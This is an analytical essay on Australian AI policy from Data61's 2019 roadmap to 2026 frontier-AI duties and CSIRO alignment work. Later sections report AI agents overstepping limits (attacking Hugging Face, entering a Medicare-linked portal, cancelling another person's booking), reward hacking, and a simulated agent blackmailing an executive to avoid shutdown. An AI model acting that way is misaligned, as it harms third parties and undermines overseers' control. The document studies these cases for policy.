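Even so, a low probability was a poor reason to exclude it by the standards of their own risk table. There, an "unlikely" event with "critical" consequences is an extreme risk, and even a "rare" one is high. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties that risk ratings can't capture. If nobody can put a meaningful probability on such events, that is a reason to study the uncertainty, because leaving the risk out has the same practical effect as rating it at zero.

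### The safety case against the roadmap

A critic concerned with AI safety could first object that the roadmap divides AI by industry. The same general-purpose model might advise a patient, write code for a bank and help a criminal with a scam. A health regulator would be concerned only with the first use. A plan organised around health, cities and natural resources makes nobody responsible for testing the model itself.

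The critic could add that most of the relevant companies are overseas and have no obligation to follow Australia's voluntary principles. Dawson and colleagues also expected much of the AI used in Australia to come from abroad, and thought regulation could influence foreign developers only "to a point". However, their chapter on driverless cars describes a partial solution. Australia helps negotiate international vehicle safety standards and then writes them into national law. Unlike the voluntary principles, these standards bind foreign carmakers, which must meet them to sell cars in Australia.

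An agency that hopes for more AI funding also has little reason to dwell on AI's dangers. Daly and colleagues pointed out that Data61 was developing AI for the government while drafting its ethical framework. They were writing about the discussion paper, five months before the roadmap came out, but the concern applies at least as strongly to a document meant to promote the industry.

This last argument is the weakest of the three, because Data61 also produced the discussion paper, which describes a long series of AI failures. Some of the same people worked on both documents, and Data61 wrote frankly about harm when the government asked for a paper on ethics but said little about it when asked for an industry plan. What the government asked for therefore seems to explain more of this difference than Data61's own interests do.

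### How much of this is hindsight?

The commission is also the roadmap's best defence. The budget had funded a separate ethics framework, so it was reasonable to keep most of the ethics out of the industry plan. Experts disagreed about where AI was heading. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI who reviewed both documents, had campaigned against autonomous weapons but also argued that runaway machine intelligence might never arrive.

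But safety research was already an established field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, had described how a machine can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision instead of cleaning. This is part of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Dawson and colleagues also wrote that technology should be "aligned with human values", but treated this mainly as a matter of good management and said little about the technical problem.

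In 2016, three years before the roadmap, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at every task. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. This supports Data61's view that general AI was unlikely by 2030. But the median researcher put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

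Other warnings came in 2019 itself:

- In February, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months.
- In May, Australia and the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI. One of them says that AI systems should be safe throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse. Hajkowicz and colleagues reported that Australia had approved these principles, but not what the country would have to do to meet the one on safety.
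- Also in May, Chinese researchers published principles that called for long-term planning for the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent supported them, Daly and colleagues reported, so the subject was not too speculative for large technology companies.

The concern had also reached Australia. Data61's authors introduced their discussion paper in The Conversation with *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical* (2019). A reprint of that article listed as further reading a piece by Paul Salmon and two colleagues that urged immediate action on the risks of advanced AI.

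The roadmap can fairly be criticised for not recommending research on AI safety, though the omission is small. It listed research and development as one of its seven foundations, and it acknowledged that nobody yet knew enough to apply many proposed systems safely. It could have recommended safety research in the same paragraph without going beyond its commission. Such research would also have met the roadmap's own criterion of existing strength, because the Australian National University had trained two well-known safety researchers, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, who had both gone on to work at DeepMind.

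Pressure to address the lack of binding rules came from within Australia. The Australian Human Rights Commission had been studying new technology since 2018, and in January 2019 it asked whether the country needed a new body to lead on responsible innovation. In December, a month after the roadmap, it proposed laws requiring organisations to tell people when AI played a material part in an important decision about them. It also proposed a moratorium on some uses of facial recognition and an independent AI Safety Commissioner.

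The proposals did not yet exist when Hajkowicz and his co-authors were writing, but Data61 knew about the project, because the discussion paper describes it. The commission was concerned about discrimination, privacy and accountability, not loss of control. A stronger law along these lines would have dealt with many of the cases in the discussion paper but few of the problems that worried AI safety researchers.

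### Chatbots and suicide

In the roadmap, Hajkowicz and colleagues praised Lifeline's Twitter chatbot as "always there and always ready to help", and expected such systems to play a growing role in reducing depression and suicide. They said that chatbots can't replace human counsellors. But they did not mention that a chatbot might make a person at risk worse, and their source was an article whose title is a question about whether chatbots have a role in suicide prevention.

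The discussion paper by Dawson and colleagues warned that bad data can corrupt an AI system, using the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, which Lifeline later used. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The case also shows that a chatbot can behave very differently in public from how its developers intended.

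Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, now treats conversations about suicide as one of the dangers of chatbots. In October 2025 it ordered four companies that offer AI companions to explain how they protect children from harms including sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

These products differ from the Lifeline chatbot in the roadmap, which was meant to help people start a difficult conversation and then put them in touch with a human. A companion app is designed to hold the conversation itself, for as long as the user likes. The realism that the roadmap anticipated can also make a chatbot more persuasive when it gives dangerous advice, and easier to confide in instead of a counsellor.

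## How did Australian policy and CSIRO's own research move beyond it after 2022?

In June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the federal industry department asked the public whether voluntary principles were still enough. The 20 questions in its discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, included which risks existing laws missed, whether the government should ban any uses of AI outright, and whether the rules should be voluntary or compulsory.

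The paper also covered generative AI. It defined large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and asked how risk-based rules could apply to them. This was hard to answer because the department's draft scheme sorted AI by use, with stricter requirements for a surgical robot than for a spam filter. A language model can be used for both trivial and dangerous work, so it doesn't fit a single risk level.

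The department received more than 500 submissions. Nearly all submitters wanted the government to do more to prevent harm, but they disagreed about whether that required new laws or better use of existing ones. Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, organised an open letter asking the government to recognise that catastrophic outcomes were possible and to support safety research. Data61 had left both topics out of its 2019 documents.

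### The mandatory guardrails

In its interim response of January 2024, the government conceded that existing laws often applied only after someone had been harmed, and that voluntary commitments would not be enough for high-risk AI. Its promise to consult on binding duties was the main break with the 2019 approach.

The department followed in September 2024 with two lists of ten guardrails, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which companies could adopt straight away, and a proposal for mandatory guardrails. Nine of the ten were essentially the same in both lists, including testing AI systems and monitoring them after release, keeping humans able to intervene, letting people challenge decisions, and keeping records that outsiders can check. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people affected, while the tenth proposed mandatory one was a formal assessment of whether the organisation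 had complied with the rest. That assessment was a useful addition because companies had been poor judges of their own practices in the Responsible AI Index.

The mandatory guardrails would have covered high-risk uses, such as decisions that affect someone's legal rights or safety, and also general-purpose models, whatever their use. The department counted a model as general-purpose if people could use it or adapt it for a variety of purposes. It reasoned that the developer should have duties before anyone deployed the model, since nobody could foresee all those purposes. This would have filled the gap in the roadmap's industry-by-industry approach, which made nobody responsible for the model itself. But the definition was so broad that it could have given developers of small, fairly weak models the same duties as developers of the most capable ones.

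A Senate inquiry backed the idea two months later and called for a dedicated law on high-risk AI that would cover general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The inquiry also warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because nobody fully understood its capabilities, as Muscat reported in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (2024). The committee's two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted to protect national security, intellectual property and democracy without sacrificing AI's opportunities. The government did not table its reply until April 2026, according to the publication history of the Australian Government (2026) response, and had already changed its position by then.

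### Why the government dropped them

The Productivity Commission made the main case for a retreat in August 2025. It argued that most harms from AI are familiar ones, such as fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and that existing laws already cover many of them. It wanted the government to review those laws first, fix any gaps, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete, because it thought badly designed rules could prevent much of the productivity gain it expected from AI.

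The government largely took this advice in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the mandatory guardrails. It makes each regulator responsible for AI in its own field, building on existing law. For example, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical software, and a Treasury review found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of anything else. The National AI Centre had condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "essential practices" for businesses.

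This position was more serious than the one in 2019. Several of the reviews had taken place, and the government named artificial general intelligence, which Data61 had set aside, as a possible future threat. It also promised to legislate if existing law proved inadequate. An existing medical regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would, and it can act without waiting for a new law.

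But the approach works best for harms in fields that already have a regulator. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% of surveyed experts rated current government measures inadequate against the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For AI agents taking unauthorised actions, 80% rated the measures inadequate and 11% adequate. The group campaigns for stronger rules, and experts who already shared its concerns may have been more willing to take part. The survey also measures opinions about the law, so it can't show that the abandoned guardrails would have worked. Still, these two threats are a fair test of the approach, because neither belongs to a single industry and both depend on choices developers make before an Australian regulator sees a product.

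### The Australian AI Safety Institute

To address this problem, the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, a body that could study the models, on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The institute covers "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms to people who use it or are affected by it. In 2019 no Australian agency had the job of testing advanced AI.

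In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The institute advises regulators, but it is not one itself and cannot penalise companies.

In July 2026 Charlton described the institute's first months in a Sydney speech, *AI Safety Forum*. Within a month of opening, the institute, headed by Kate Conroy, was testing frontier models with technical partners. In May Australia had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share methods and expertise. The institute was also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on what happens when many AI agents interact. One agent can pass false information or malicious instructions to the next, and failures can occur even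 if each company's agent works as intended.

The institute had also recruited Paul Salmon, who called for action on advanced AI in 2019, to lead its research on safety science.

### The return to binding rules

The government's first move back towards binding rules was mostly about data centres. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced Australian Standards for AI. According to Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their electricity use when the grid needs it and use water efficiently. The source of Australia's computing power had become central to AI policy, though the 2019 roadmap had barely considered it.

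Albanese also promised that companies could not train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* noted that the government gave no details of how this would work. The following week, ministers announced separate consumer safety priorities, including a legal duty of care for digital services, as GovTech Review reported in *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026).

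A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is coordinating the standards. Its other task is to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. This resembles the conflict of interest that critics saw at Data61 in 2019, but it could have greater consequences because the office is helping to write law.

Then, in September, OpenAI told the government that in June one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access to a private section of a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme. The company reported this to a generic email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The delay exposed a weakness in the December plan, since regulators can't use existing law against an incident they don't know about.

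Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) described it as the opposition's initiative. In October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of safety incidents.

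On 10 November Albanese proposed a regulator for frontier AI and six safety and security duties for the companies that develop it. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Xinhua reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) that the regulator could impose "significant penalties".

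The same day, the government published a rapid review it had commissioned after OpenAI's disclosure, and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and another concerned criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The government has committed only to considering the reporting duty, but such a duty would be a large change from 2019. Companies would be legally required to report when a model did something its developer had not intended, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

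The November proposal is narrower than the 2024 guardrails because it applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It would not help someone whom an ordinary algorithm had wrongly refused a loan or a job. Many of the cases in Data61's ethics paper were of that kind, and existing law still governs them. The proposal is stronger than the guardrails in that frontier developers would answer to a dedicated regulator and their duties would cover training, which is when the Medicare incident happened.

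The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them and report serious incidents, so Albanese overstated Australia's position when he called it "a first mover in this space". Australia's approach is closer to the vehicle standards that Data61 described in 2019. It will work only while foreign developers want to operate in Australia enough to comply.

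None of this is law yet. The government has set no date for introducing the frontier bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The July standards have a clearer timetable, but accounts of it differ. Albanese and his ministers expected the standards to be law early in 2027, while Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported only that legislation would reach parliament by then.

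The joint committee released its final report about a week before the 30 November deadline. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the report has more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and it backs the proposed regulator. The committee also supported data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies, Telecompaper reported in *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

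David Pocock, an independent senator, dissented at length. According to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, he accused both major parties of chasing investment and "not taking the risks of AI seriously", and wanted to pause all data centre approvals until strict rules were in place. His charge is too strong, because both parties support new safety rules. But the government does want frontier companies to invest in Australia while it decides how strictly to regulate them, which gives the companies some leverage over the bill.

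### CSIRO's work on alignment

CSIRO's researchers moved towards AI safety through their work on ethics. In the early 2020s Liming Zhu and colleagues at Data61 compiled a catalogue of design patterns, reusable solutions that software engineers could use to put broad ethical principles into practice. Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, now sits on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Its 2026 edition reported early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models.

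In August 2026 Zhu wrote that the alignment problem was "both real and urgent", in CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026). Zhu's argument does not depend on the superintelligent machines that Data61 had set aside in 2019. It rests on recent cases in which AI agents pursued a goal in ways that nobody had asked for:

- OpenAI's agents, trying to solve a set of test problems, left their testing environment and attacked another company that they inferred might hold the answers.
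- An Australian asked a personal assistant to book gym classes and then to move them up a waiting list. The assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation.
- Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet and carried on attacking.

Zhu thinks rules against hacking or cancelling other people's bookings help, but that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, and an agent also has to recognise when a rule applies. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish defence from offence. Zhu therefore asks how much judgement should be in the model and how much in a separate supervisory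 system, and who should control that system.

These cases are good evidence that misalignment now happens in real AI systems, but they are too few to show how common it is. CSIRO does alignment research, so it has an interest in calling the problem urgent, just as it had an interest in promoting AI in 2019. But the developers themselves disclosed two of the three cases, and they had little to gain by inventing them.

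CSIRO is leading an alignment project, with support from the AI Safety Institute and British partners, on how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. A person can check one answer from a chatbot, but not every step that thousands of agents take. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

Job cuts do not appear to have stopped this work. In November 2025 CSIRO announced it would cut 300 to 350 research jobs, mostly in environment, health, agriculture and minerals, and the project with the institute began after that. The cuts fell more directly on the kind of expertise the roadmap had wanted to combine with AI. They could still affect the safety research if CSIRO has less money for shared staff and equipment.

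### Charlton in 2019 and 2026

The "Charlton A" among the roadmap's AlphaBeta authors is the same Andrew Charlton. An economist, he co-founded the consultancy and entered parliament in 2022.

His July speech shares some of the roadmap's reasoning. Like the roadmap, he compared AI to electricity, and he argued that safety helps the industry because people use technology they trust. He called a lack of trust the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI, a concern similar to the roadmap's "trust hurdle".

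The rest of the speech has no counterpart in the roadmap. Charlton listed biological weapons risks, mass persuasion by chatbots and agents acting with little oversight, and put misalignment "above all" of them. He described a boat-racing program from 2016 that learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, and a more recent model that hacked a chess game it was losing. His third example was an AI agent in a simulated company that blackmailed an executive in 96% of trials after discovering that the executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair.

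The roadmap could have included the boat-racing case, which was three years old when it came out. But Charlton was only one of its twelve authors, and the roadmap does not show what he thought about advanced AI. He gave the speech as a minister with a safety institute to promote. The contrast is therefore better evidence of a change in what the government considered worth discussing than of a change in his own views.

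Charlton urged his audience to deal with such behaviour "while it's still confined to the testing lab". OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal the month before, but the company had not yet told the government.
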